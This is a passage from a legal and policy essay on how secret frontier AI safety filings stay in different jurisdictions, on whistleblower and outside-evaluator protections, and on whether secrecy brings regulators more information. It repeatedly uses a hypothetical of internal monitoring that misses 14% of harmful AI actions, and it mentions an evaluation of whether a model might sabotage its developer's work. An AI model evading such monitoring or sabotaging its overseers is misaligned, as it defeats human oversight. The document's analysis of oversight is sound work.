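An audit is less useful if the company decides how much of it others can read. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which drew on the three state acts. Khan argued that the permitted grounds for redaction were broad enough to cover almost anything, that nobody would settle disputes about them, and that the proposed audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its redactions were fair. Khan proposed filing a confidential, unredacted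 copy with a regulator and appointing someone to rule on contested redactions.

This criticism applies only partly to the Illinois audit. The auditor sees the full documents and checks compliance with all of Section 10, including the rule that redactions be necessary, so could report that a company had blacked out a miss rate without good reason. But the company then redacts the auditor's report as well, and no official routinely sees what the company removed. The attorney general could sue a company that publishes a non-compliant document, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

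The federal substitution clause could create a further gap. In California and New York, a company that follows an approved federal standard satisfies only the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, the company counts as complying with the whole act "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so it might argue that it doesn't have to file internal-use summaries either. The agency would have a good counterargument if the federal standard didn't cover internal use, but the act could have been clearer.

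### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign the code promise to give the AI Office their full safety framework and, by the time they put a model on the EU market, a Model Report with their risk assessments and safeguards. They can redact these documents only where national security law requires it. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms.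 Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

EU officials thus receive full assessments, while American state officials receive summaries. EU officials can also demand further documents and evaluate a model themselves, with access to its source code if necessary. But the Model Report is due when a model reaches the market, so a company that only uses a model in-house might not have to file one with the AI Office. The sample summary therefore has no exact European equivalent. The closest is the Model Report the company would file if it later sold the monitored model in Europe.

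Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

#### What officials must keep quiet

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, as well as investigations and security. Authorities can ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers and must delete it once they no longer need it.

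Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information with one another and warn the public. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that protects it adequately. The article also recognises the exceptions in the EU's trade-secrets directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

This mainly limits how information may be handled. Unlike section 1422 in New York, it doesn't exempt a class of documents from the EU's access law.

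#### What a requester could get

That access law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives EU citizens and people or organisations based in the EU a right to documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections and investigations, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, with no exception for the public interest. If only part of a document is exempt, the Commission must release the rest.

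This would seem to favour withholding the training method and the password in the sample summary and releasing the miss rate. In practice much depends on how specifically the Commission must justify a refusal. Its officials must normally examine each document and explain how disclosure would do foreseeable harm. For some files, such as those in merger and state-aid cases, EU courts let the Commission presume harm. The requester must then rebut the presumption or identify a specific public interest that outweighs the harm, and a general appeal to transparency isn't enough.

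A case from EU drug regulation is more encouraging for requesters. In *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020), a company tried to stop the EU's medicines agency from releasing a clinical study report on a drug for muscular dystrophy. The Court of Justice allowed the release, holding that no general presumption of confidentiality protected the report and that the company had to explain specifically how release would harm the company. The science writer in *Seife* lost a suit for similar documents from the American drug regulator.

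A Model Report resembles a clinical study report in that it contains a company's evidence that its product is safe enough to sell. It also resembles a merger file, because it contains commercial plans and goes to officials who may later take action against the company. Article 78 gives the Commission a further argument for a presumption of confidentiality. If a court accepted that argument, the EU's balancing test might protect whole documents almost as well as California's exemption does. A requester who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

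The public gets fairly little information without requesting it. Companies that sign the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the content used to train a model, but this contains little about safety. California has a firmer requirement to publish a framework, although its officials receive less information than the EU's.

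### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law requiring frontier developers to file anything comparable. Its AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models with the companies' permission. Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also let it attack their safety filters.

Companies therefore decide what to hand over, and the agreements they reach with the institute decide who sees it. Anyone in the world can ask for the resulting records under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. Several exemptions could apply to the sample summary:

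- **Confidence (section 41).** This covers information obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. The act has no separate public-interest test here, but a court would ask whether the public interest justified the breach.
- **Commercial interests (section 43).** This covers trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. The department must release it anyway unless the public interest in secrecy is the stronger.
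- **National security (section 24).** The same public-interest test applies. A minister can certify that the exemption is needed, and the certificate is conclusive unless a tribunal overturns it.
- **Security bodies (section 23).** Information that came from, or relates to, bodies such as the intelligence agency GCHQ is exempt without any balancing.

If the company gave the institute the sample summary in confidence, section 41 would probably protect the training method and the password. Protection for the miss rate is less certain, because a requester could point to the public interest in knowing whether a dangerous model is under control. The company would probably still win if it had a clear written promise of confidentiality.

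If the institute measured the 14% itself, the department would probably need a different exemption, because section 41 covers only information obtained from another person. It could argue that disclosure would harm the company's sales, or, under section 36, on the effective conduct of public affairs, that disclosure would lead developers to stop volunteering their models. Both arguments have to pass the public-interest test. A requester who loses can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can appeal to a tribunal.

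#### Access followed by publication

The institute often publishes findings without a request, including results from tests of models that companies had not yet released. It could publish a result like entry (c) in the same way, because a figure for how well monitoring works doesn't reveal the company's training method or password. By contrast, CAISI's best-known published evaluations are of Chinese models that anyone can download.

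The practice shows that a government can keep a company's material private and still publish findings about its models. However, publication is at the institute's discretion. No statute requires it to publish a particular result, and readers can't tell which results it left out. A developer that dislikes a finding can also refuse access to its next model.

### Comparing the four

| | What developers hand over | Who may see it | What the public gets | Who can override secrecy |
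|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (from January 2027) | Internal-use summaries, incident reports, registration details | Authorised staff; other government bodies if the office shares it | Redacted frameworks and transparency reports, a list of registered developers | The office can share reports and make rules that require companies to publish more |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Staff with a need to know; the auditor sees full documents | The same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | The agency or attorney general can share incident reports, but has no express power to share summaries |
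| European Union | Full frameworks and Model Reports from companies that sign the Code; incident reports | The AI Office and others applying the act; some foreign regulators | Summaries where necessary to address risk; more on request | The Commission or EU courts, if the public interest is strong enough |
| United Kingdom | Whatever companies agree to show | Institute staff and others the agreements allow | Findings the institute chooses to publish; more on request | The Information Commissioner and tribunals; ministers can certify a need for secrecy |

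New York and Illinois use categorical exemptions, so an official only has to identify the type of document. The EU and the UK mostly require officials to assess harm, and often the public interest too. A requester can dispute that assessment, and its result can change over time. The exposed password could become releasable once engineers have fixed the fault, whereas the state exemptions have no expiry date.

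A balancing test doesn't guarantee that the public sees more, though. A presumption of harm in the EU or a duty of confidence in the UK could keep the whole sample summary from the public. Companies may also find a balancing test harder to rely on because, when they submit a document, they can't know how a court will weigh it years later.

It matters at least as much whether secrecy covers only what companies submit or also what overseers conclude. New York and Illinois require little disclosure of conclusions. Their offices must report on incidents each year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Illinois's auditors will reach conclusions about named companies, but those companies can then redact them. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself, but the AI Act doesn't require it to publish the results. Of the four, only the UK regularly publishes findings while keeping the inputs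 private, and no law requires it to continue.

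## Can employees and outside testers speak when the records are closed?

A records exemption governs only what a government office has to release. The engineer who measured the 14% miss rate still knows the figure, and an outside tester and an official at Cal OES might too. Contracts or laws restrict what all three can say, with exceptions that mostly let them talk to the government. None clearly lets them give the figure to a journalist.

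### What companies can forbid their staff

AI companies' employment contracts normally forbid staff to reveal confidential information. An engineer who gave the sample summary to a newspaper could be fired and sued for breach of contract. If the leak included the training method, the company could also sue under trade-secret law.

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate committee about agreements that barred people from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. He testified that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity. The San Francisco Public Press recounted his testimony in a December 2025 investigation of SB 53.

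Under a California statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), employers can't stop staff from disclosing their working conditions, but staff still can't reveal proprietary information or trade secrets. The engineer could perhaps tell a reporter that the company had halved the monitoring team, though a court might not count that as a working condition, but the miss rate is almost certainly proprietary.

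### The staff SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 overrides these contracts for a small group of "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition excludes a recruiter who overhears a worrying conversation but probably covers an engineer who tests the monitoring.

A frontier developer can't punish covered employees for reporting certain concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The same protection applies when they report to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include legislators, the press or Cal OES, even though Cal OES holds the internal-use risk summaries.

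Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found the list unclear about whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The term fairly clearly means California's, because the act requires "the Attorney General" to report to California's Legislature on these employees' complaints, but the question about members of Congress remains open.

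The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals one of two things. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A 14% miss rate might not be enough, since the engineer would have to connect it to a possible catastrophe under the act's definition.

The second is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, which is often easier to show. If the company's published safety framework promised that monitoring would catch 95% of harmful actions, or if the company told Cal OES that monitoring missed only 4%, the engineer could report a violation without predicting a catastrophe.

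If the company fires the engineer, the engineer only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. However, Luskin points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay or damages, and that it permits arbitration agreements, which would keep many disputes out of open court.

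Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to file a complaint. They must send monthly updates to the employee who complained and show complaints every quarter to officers and directors, except any whom a complaint accuses. This channel may well fix more problems than the external route, but it doesn't inform anyone outside the company.

Employee reports to the Attorney General are exempt from records requests, but the Attorney General can send them to the Legislature. The drafters may not have intended it, but lawmakers could therefore get the 14% figure from the engineer's complaint even though Cal OES couldn't volunteer it from the company's filing.

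### Other staff, and reports to legislators

California's general whistleblower law, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), covers employees in any role. They can report suspected violations of the law to any government agency, including Cal OES, and give information to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". That should include a legislative committee holding a hearing on AI oversight, but probably not a single legislator who takes a call outside any formal inquiry. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

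This law became more useful when SB 53 passed, because a company that breaks SB 53 now violates a state statute. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of staff who aren't "covered" to report such violations under the older law. So the recruiter might be protected after all, if the overheard conversation was about hiding a critical safety incident from the state.

But the general law doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. It also lets employers enforce the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that SB 53's employee provisions don't contain. A covered employee could therefore give the Attorney General the training method in entry (a) if it was relevant to the complaint, but a colleague on the sales team who gave it to a legislative committee couldn't rely on the general law. The miss rate would be safer to reveal, because it is less likely to be a trade secret.

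### The federal immunity for trade secrets

Federal law fills part of this gap. The Government Publishing Office's *§ 1833. Exceptions to prohibitions* (2025) protects individuals from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also protects them when they reveal a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public can't read.

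Employers must mention this immunity in contracts about confidential information. The Government Publishing Office's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* extends that duty to contracts with contractors and consultants. A company that leaves out the notice can still sue a worker who leaks, but it can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees. The immunity doesn't cover breaking into a system to get the material.

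The immunity covers the salesperson who took the training method to a committee if the committee received it in confidence and the salesperson suspected a violation. It would defeat a trade-secret lawsuit, but it wouldn't stop the company from firing the salesperson, because it doesn't ban retaliation. It also doesn't apply to disclosures to a journalist or the public, however serious the violation.

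### Outside testers

SB 53 originally protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that protection in early September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 53* (2025) that the change left out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). The general law treats some "client employers" as employers, which probably helps staffing-agency workers but probably not the staff of an independent evaluator.

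An evaluator's freedom to speak therefore depends largely on its agreement with the developer. The best-documented examples come from METR.

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, though METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information. METR didn't change any conclusions because of their review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on access the public now has. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

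In the report, METR estimated an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It justified the estimate partly with confidential information from OpenAI, and readers are not told what that information was. METR staff member Sato published an online list of the redactions in its earlier report on GPT-5, which included details of OpenAI's assurances to METR and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions, which is reassuring but hard for an outsider to check.

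METR seems to have got better terms in 2026. Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then published a review that discussed the redactions in Anthropic's public version. This gave readers an outside opinion on the redactions, though they still couldn't see the missing passages.

For a 2026 joint exercise with four developers, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's announcement, copied in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

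Even so, the companies had a good deal of influence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any of them could have left the exercise without public notice. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, omitted some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what future assessments make public.

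A company's strongest sanction against an evaluator is probably refusing it access to the next model. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, so companies can't threaten to withhold a fee, but they supply the access and computing credits it uses, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR also limits who could leak. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This is sensible security, but it leaves very few people who could raise an alarm.

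#### Could a tester go to a regulator?

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes OpenAI's control over publication but doesn't mention any right to take a concern to a regulator against OpenAI's wishes. Nondisclosure agreements often allow disclosures that a law or court requires, so METR could probably answer a subpoena, but volunteering the information would be riskier.

A tester could report a critical safety incident through the Cal OES channel for public reports. But using that channel doesn't release the tester from a nondisclosure agreement, and a high miss rate isn't by itself a critical safety incident.

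The federal immunity would help a tester who suspected a violation and reported it in confidence. But it protects "an individual", so it may not protect the evaluator as an organisation. It also covers only liability under trade-secret law, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that hide wrongdoing, but an evaluator that relied on a judge to do so would risk its access, and perhaps its budget.

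Developers and evaluators could remove most of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance to a short clause that lets the evaluator tell a named regulator, in confidence, about any serious danger it finds. The developer's secrets would stay within the government, and the evaluator wouldn't need permission to report the danger.

### Officials who have read the file

A CAISI official who leaked the sample summary to a reporter would risk prison under the Trade Secrets Act. SB 53 sets no penalty for a Cal OES official who breaks its need-to-know rule by doing the same, but the office could presumably discipline them.

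The Cal OES official may have more freedom to talk about the office itself. A separate California law protects people who tell an investigating committee of the Legislature about "improper governmental activity". PEER (2022), a group that supports whistleblowers in public service, says the term includes gross misconduct, incompetence and inefficiency as well as lawbreaking. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, a state employee who uses official authority to obstruct such a disclosure may have to pay damages. The law doesn't authorise anyone to reveal information that another law keeps secret.

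So the official could probably tell a committee that the office had received an alarming test result in March and hadn't contacted the company by June, but should leave out the 14% figure and the company's methods. Legislators would still learn whether the state had acted on the filing, which they couldn't learn from the filing itself.

### Are the protections an illusion?

The San Francisco Public Press argued that SB 53 misleadingly appears to offer broad protection. Its main complaint was that the law protects employees only if harm has already happened or they correctly predict a catastrophe. It based this on the definition of a critical safety incident, because three of the definition's four categories require actual harm.

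That seems to be a misreading, because SB 53 uses the definition to decide which employees it covers, not what they can report. They can report a "foreseeable and material risk", or any violation of the act's transparency rules, before anyone gets hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the employee only needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is still high and could easily keep a cautious employee quiet.

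The newspaper's criticism of who qualifies for protection is much stronger. It found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Luskin likewise prefers a federal bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover former employees and independent contractors and require only that they report in good faith.

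Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower wording. He told the newspaper that if too many people qualified, some would use the protections unfairly, and that AI companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid public disputes. The worry about unfair complaints is reasonable, although the "reasonable cause" test already addresses some of it. The trade-secret argument is weak because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and colleagues, so including contractors wouldn't have protected disclosures to a newspaper. Federal law also already lets contractors reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence when they suspect a violation.

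Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, emphasised that it protects people who report unsafe but legal practices. The newspaper pointed out that other industries already have such protections. SB 53 extends them to safety staff at AI companies in California, where the state's general whistleblower law covers only violations of the law. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to this addition because researchers may disagree about what counts as a danger, and a violation of the law is a clearer standard.

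On balance, "illusion" is too strong for the engineer on the monitoring team and close to right for an outside tester.

### Who would find out?

These routes mostly move information from one part of government to another. The engineer's complaint would at least reach the Attorney General, who can sue the company, unlike Cal OES, which holds the summary. That makes it a useful check on a misleading filing but a weaker check on the government, because the Attorney General could also fail to act on the complaint.

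The public is entitled to much less information. The Attorney General's annual report on employee complaints will be anonymised, and an evaluator can publish confidential results only as far as its agreement allows. The public would be most likely to hear about the 14% miss rate if officials chose to reveal it, either in a lawsuit by the Attorney General against the company or at an open hearing of a legislative committee.

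## Does promising secrecy bring governments more information?

Defenders of confidential filings usually argue that companies will tell officials more if nobody else can read what they submit. Almost all the evidence on this comes from other industries, and it is mixed. Pilots report far more to an agency that hides their names than they did to their regulator. But companies have cut back on sharing cyber threats with the federal government, even though a law keeps what they share secret.

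### Why a company might hold back

Lawyers reviewing a draft of the sample summary for the company would worry that a rival could copy the training method or a thief could use the exposed password. They would also worry that someone harmed by the model could quote the 14% miss rate in a lawsuit as an admission that the company knew its monitoring was weak. The lawyers could reduce these risks without lying by replacing the figure with "generally effective" and cutting the other two entries to a sentence each. If the filing is voluntary, they could advise the company not to send it.

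Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance might also discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, in case they have to disclose what they find. This would be worse than a vague filing because, if nobody ran the monitoring test, even the engineers wouldn't learn about the 14%, and the company would have nothing to report under SB 53.

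The California expert report on frontier AI, by Bommasani and colleagues, broadly supports confidential filing. It argues that sensitive commercial information that is hard to publish can go to the government "at little risk" if the government can assure companies that its information security is good. It also accepts that officials may keep incident reports confidential to protect proprietary information.

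However, the risk in that reasoning is mainly that a competitor gets hold of something valuable, and the main remedy is good security, which a records exemption doesn't provide. Bommasani and colleagues also hold that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and that policy should often put public disclosure first because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. Their argument is a stronger case for giving officials more information than for giving the public less.

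### Theft and embarrassment

Losing a secret and looking bad are different harms. If a rival copies a company's training method, the company loses the benefit of research it paid for, and other companies may do less research as a result. If customers read about the miss rate of the company's monitoring and switch to a competitor with better monitoring, the company loses money, but the customers are better off and the company has a reason to fix the problem.

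A document's subject doesn't always show whether it can safely be made public. Charnock and colleagues say a company can generally describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weakness, but details of the safeguards that catch bad behaviour could help someone evade them. They also mention a harm besides theft and embarrassment. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of computing power to internal AI research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same.

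A company can stay quiet for fear of exposing its training method or how often its monitoring fails, so a government that only wanted information might promise to keep both secret. The public would lose little by never seeing the training method, but much more by never learning how often the monitoring fails.

### When a guarantee changes the decision

An example with invented numbers shows when a promise of secrecy matters. Suppose the company would lose $30 million if rivals read the training method and $10 million, in customers and lawsuits, if the press read the miss rate. Without a guarantee, the company expects a 20% chance that a frank summary becomes public, so the expected loss from being frank is $8 million. A guarantee lowers the chance to 2%, and the expected loss to $0.8 million. Some risk remains because officials can still leak and hackers can still break in. Being frank is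 also worth $3 million to the company, because government experts might spot a fault it missed.

| | No guarantee | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the summary becoming public | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Value of officials' help | $3 million | $3 million |
| Net result of a frank summary | $5 million loss | $2.2 million gain |
| If reporting is voluntary, so omission costs nothing | Company leaves things out | Company is frank |
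| If omission risks a $1 million fine with a 10% chance of detection (expected cost $0.1 million) | Company leaves things out | Company is frank |
| If omission risks a $20 million fine with a 50% chance of detection (expected cost $10 million) | Company is frank | Company is frank |

When reporting is voluntary, whether a company is frank depends on the guarantee of secrecy. A $1 million fine, the most California can impose on a large developer for one violation, hardly changes this if the state rarely catches violators. With a larger fine and better detection, the company is frank either way, and the guarantee only saves it money. The argument that secrecy encourages candour is therefore strongest where enforcement is weak. That could be a reason either to offer secrecy under SB 53, which has no audits, or to add audits.

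A narrower guarantee that kept only the training method from the public might also be enough. The company's expected cost of being frank would fall to 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. That is less than the $3 million benefit, so the company would still report the miss rate, and the public would have some chance of seeing it. The narrower guarantee would no longer be enough if the company expected to lose more than $15 million from the bad publicity.

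Secrecy can also fail because the company fears the regulator itself. Suppose officials who saw the 14% figure would make the company spend $4 million on better monitoring. A frank summary would then leave it $1.8 million worse off, even with a full guarantee that journalists would never see the document. The government would have to promise leniency to companies that report, or make omission more expensive.

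### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has combined secrecy with leniency for fifty years. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet crashed in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines that October had foreshadowed the accident, but United had shared information about it only within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, opened a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency couldn't be the one to receive the reports.

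In April 1976 the FAA therefore handed the job to NASA, the US space agency, which had no power to punish anyone. Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it and removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to seek their identities and not to use the reports in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names included. The FAA says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA.

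NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to an account written at the time by Billings, who worked on the system. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a study of its first years, found that it was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, when its designers had expected 2,000. In 2023 the system received 106,087.

#### Was it the secrecy?

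The FAA also encouraged reporting by waiving penalties, so secrecy wasn't the only incentive. At first, if anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA took no disciplinary action against anyone involved, except in serious cases such as gross negligence.

Some evidence suggests that the waiver mattered. The FAA ran an earlier programme on near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. After about a year it withdrew the immunity, and reports fell so steeply that it abandoned the programme. This account comes from testimony by the president of a business-aviation association who was defending immunity at the time, but it is hard to dismiss entirely.

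In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed keeping anonymity and ending the waiver, which would have been a fairly clean test of whether secrecy alone would bring in reports. Pilots, controllers and a congressional subcommittee objected, and the FAA compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who filed the report, provided the FAA hadn't already caught that person breaking the rules.

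Reporting kept growing under the narrower waiver. By 1997 it had risen from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). About 42% of reports involve no broken rules, according to AOPA. Both facts suggest that many people report for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

However, some of the rest may be filing to protect themselves in case they are accused of a violation. Bond complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Reports have also increased because people can now file online and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own internal systems.

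The FAA's first attempt seems to be the most useful part of this history for AI policy. Eisenbraun traces the pilots' distrust to an earlier joint study of near misses, in which they believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted data. A promise from the agency that could punish them wasn't enough to make them report. They also needed a separate recipient and probably a more generous waiver. California also separates the recipient, Cal OES, from the enforcer, the Attorney General, but SB 53 doesn't stop one office from using what the other knows.

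NASA's guarantee also differs from California's in what it hides. NASA hides who reported an event but publishes many of the accounts, with names removed, in a searchable public database. California hides the contents of a filing, though anyone can guess most of the companies that file. NASA's method would be hard to copy for AI because there are few frontier developers, so a reader who saw an account of a strange training failure might need only a few guesses to identify the company. A pilot also mostly fears losing a licence, whereas a company fears as well that rivals will see the account, since its contents are valuable to them.

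#### More reports, but more knowledge?

A government can receive many reports and learn little from them, but Billings' figures suggest that the NASA system produced useful new information. In the first quarter NASA sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards and received 108 responses, 70 of which reported that someone was taking action. Bond, however, told Congress that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought the system had provided no significant useful data that they didn't already have. NASA's numbers are more convincing than the directors' opinion, particularly since Bond was arguing for a change that might have ended the system.

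Bond counted 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 that the FAA couldn't pursue because of the waiver, compared with 324 that it completed. The subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, replied that over a quarter of the lost enforcement actions were due to the FAA failing to ask NASA about a report in time.

Sometimes openness gives a government better information. After the government fired three-quarters of air traffic controllers during their 1981 strike, the FAA often cited a falling number of near misses as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group doubted this and used FOIA to get the raw reports from the FAA's field offices, which were separate from the reports made to NASA. According to *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress (Moore 1987), the group looked at just three of the FAA's nine regions and found a significant number of near misses that had never reached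 the national database. The FAA then investigated and raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

The FAA already had this information but hadn't used it properly. An exemption as broad as SB 53's would have let the agency refuse the request, and it might have kept citing the wrong trend. The disclosure doesn't seem to have deterred pilots from reporting near misses. They and their crews reported 758 in 1985, although the FAA had by then changed how it logged them, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

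### Cyber threats that companies may share in secret

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to the AI case because it makes promises to companies. The California Legislature's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* (2025), a state law also known as AB 979, lists the federal act's main protections. A company that shares details of a cyber threat with the government keeps its legal privileges and its rights over proprietary information. FOIA and state records laws don't apply to the shared information, and regulators can't use it for enforcement. These protections address both the risk of theft and the fear of regulators, so based on the worked example, we would expect plenty of sharing.

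The act led to an automated exchange, run by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies and agencies can send each other signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address. In 2020, however, the department's inspector general found that few participants were contributing information. In 2024 the inspector general reported that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants had fallen by more than half and the number of threat indicators they shared by about 93%.

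Secrecy and protection from regulators evidently weren't enough to keep companies sharing, though companies might have shared even less without them. The inspector general linked part of the fall to a federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. Companies can also trade warnings through private industry groups, and they have little reason to join an exchange that sends them nothing useful in return.

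#### California's version for AI

AB 979 applies a similar idea to AI. It requires the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also runs the portal for SB 53 reports, to write a "playbook" by 1 January 2027 for sharing information about cyber threats with the AI industry. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to share the potential threats and vulnerabilities they know of in those services. The playbook may let other companies share theirs voluntarily.

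The secrecy rule for the playbook is stricter than SB 53's records exemption. If a company shares information about cyber threats or defences under the playbook, that information is confidential and may go only to state employees and contractors approved as needing it. Read literally, this would stop officials from passing it to a legislator or to the federal government. The California Legislature justified the limit by citing weaknesses in the state's computer systems, which is a good reason to hide something like entry (b). That reason has little to do with entry (c), and a miss rate for a company's internal monitoring probably isn't cyber-threat information anyway.

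The playbook could allow a useful comparison between state vendors, which will have to share information, and other companies, which may be able to choose whether to. Both groups get the same secrecy, so if only the vendors send anything of substance, compulsion probably matters more than confidentiality. The comparison would be rough because vendors know different things from other companies, and outsiders could make it only if the state published the totals.

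### Crash reports with the story blacked out

Since June 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Companies risk large daily fines if they fail to report. They can mark some parts of a report as confidential business information, including the narrative of what happened.

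The order gave NHTSA information it hadn't previously collected systematically. In June 2022 the agency published the first results, which included 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months. Of these, 273 involved Teslas. The obvious reason companies reported the crashes is that they were legally required to. The numbers differ between companies partly because Tesla's cars send crash data back automatically and many other cars don't.

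Tesla for years marked its crash narratives as confidential, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has generally made its own public. Waymo's example suggests that a company can describe its crashes publicly and keep reporting them when the law requires it. But Waymo may have had less to hide, so Tesla's narratives might have been less detailed without the confidentiality option.

The option to claim confidentiality also doesn't guarantee honesty. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company could have claimed confidentiality for the narrative. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. Cruise was presumably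 worried about what the regulator would do, and a promise to keep the report from the public couldn't address that.

Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view from other reporting schemes. They cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, for example with bad reactions to vaccines. They think such schemes work better when the people reporting also want the problem solved, or when the government offers a safe harbour from penalties.

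### What AI developers have done so far

AI companies' public demands for secrecy are weak evidence about whether promising it would bring governments more information. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 had reason to ask for protection whether or not their members would otherwise withhold anything. Charnock and colleagues describe developers' worries more carefully, but they are outside researchers who inferred what a developer would reasonably fear and didn't survey companies.

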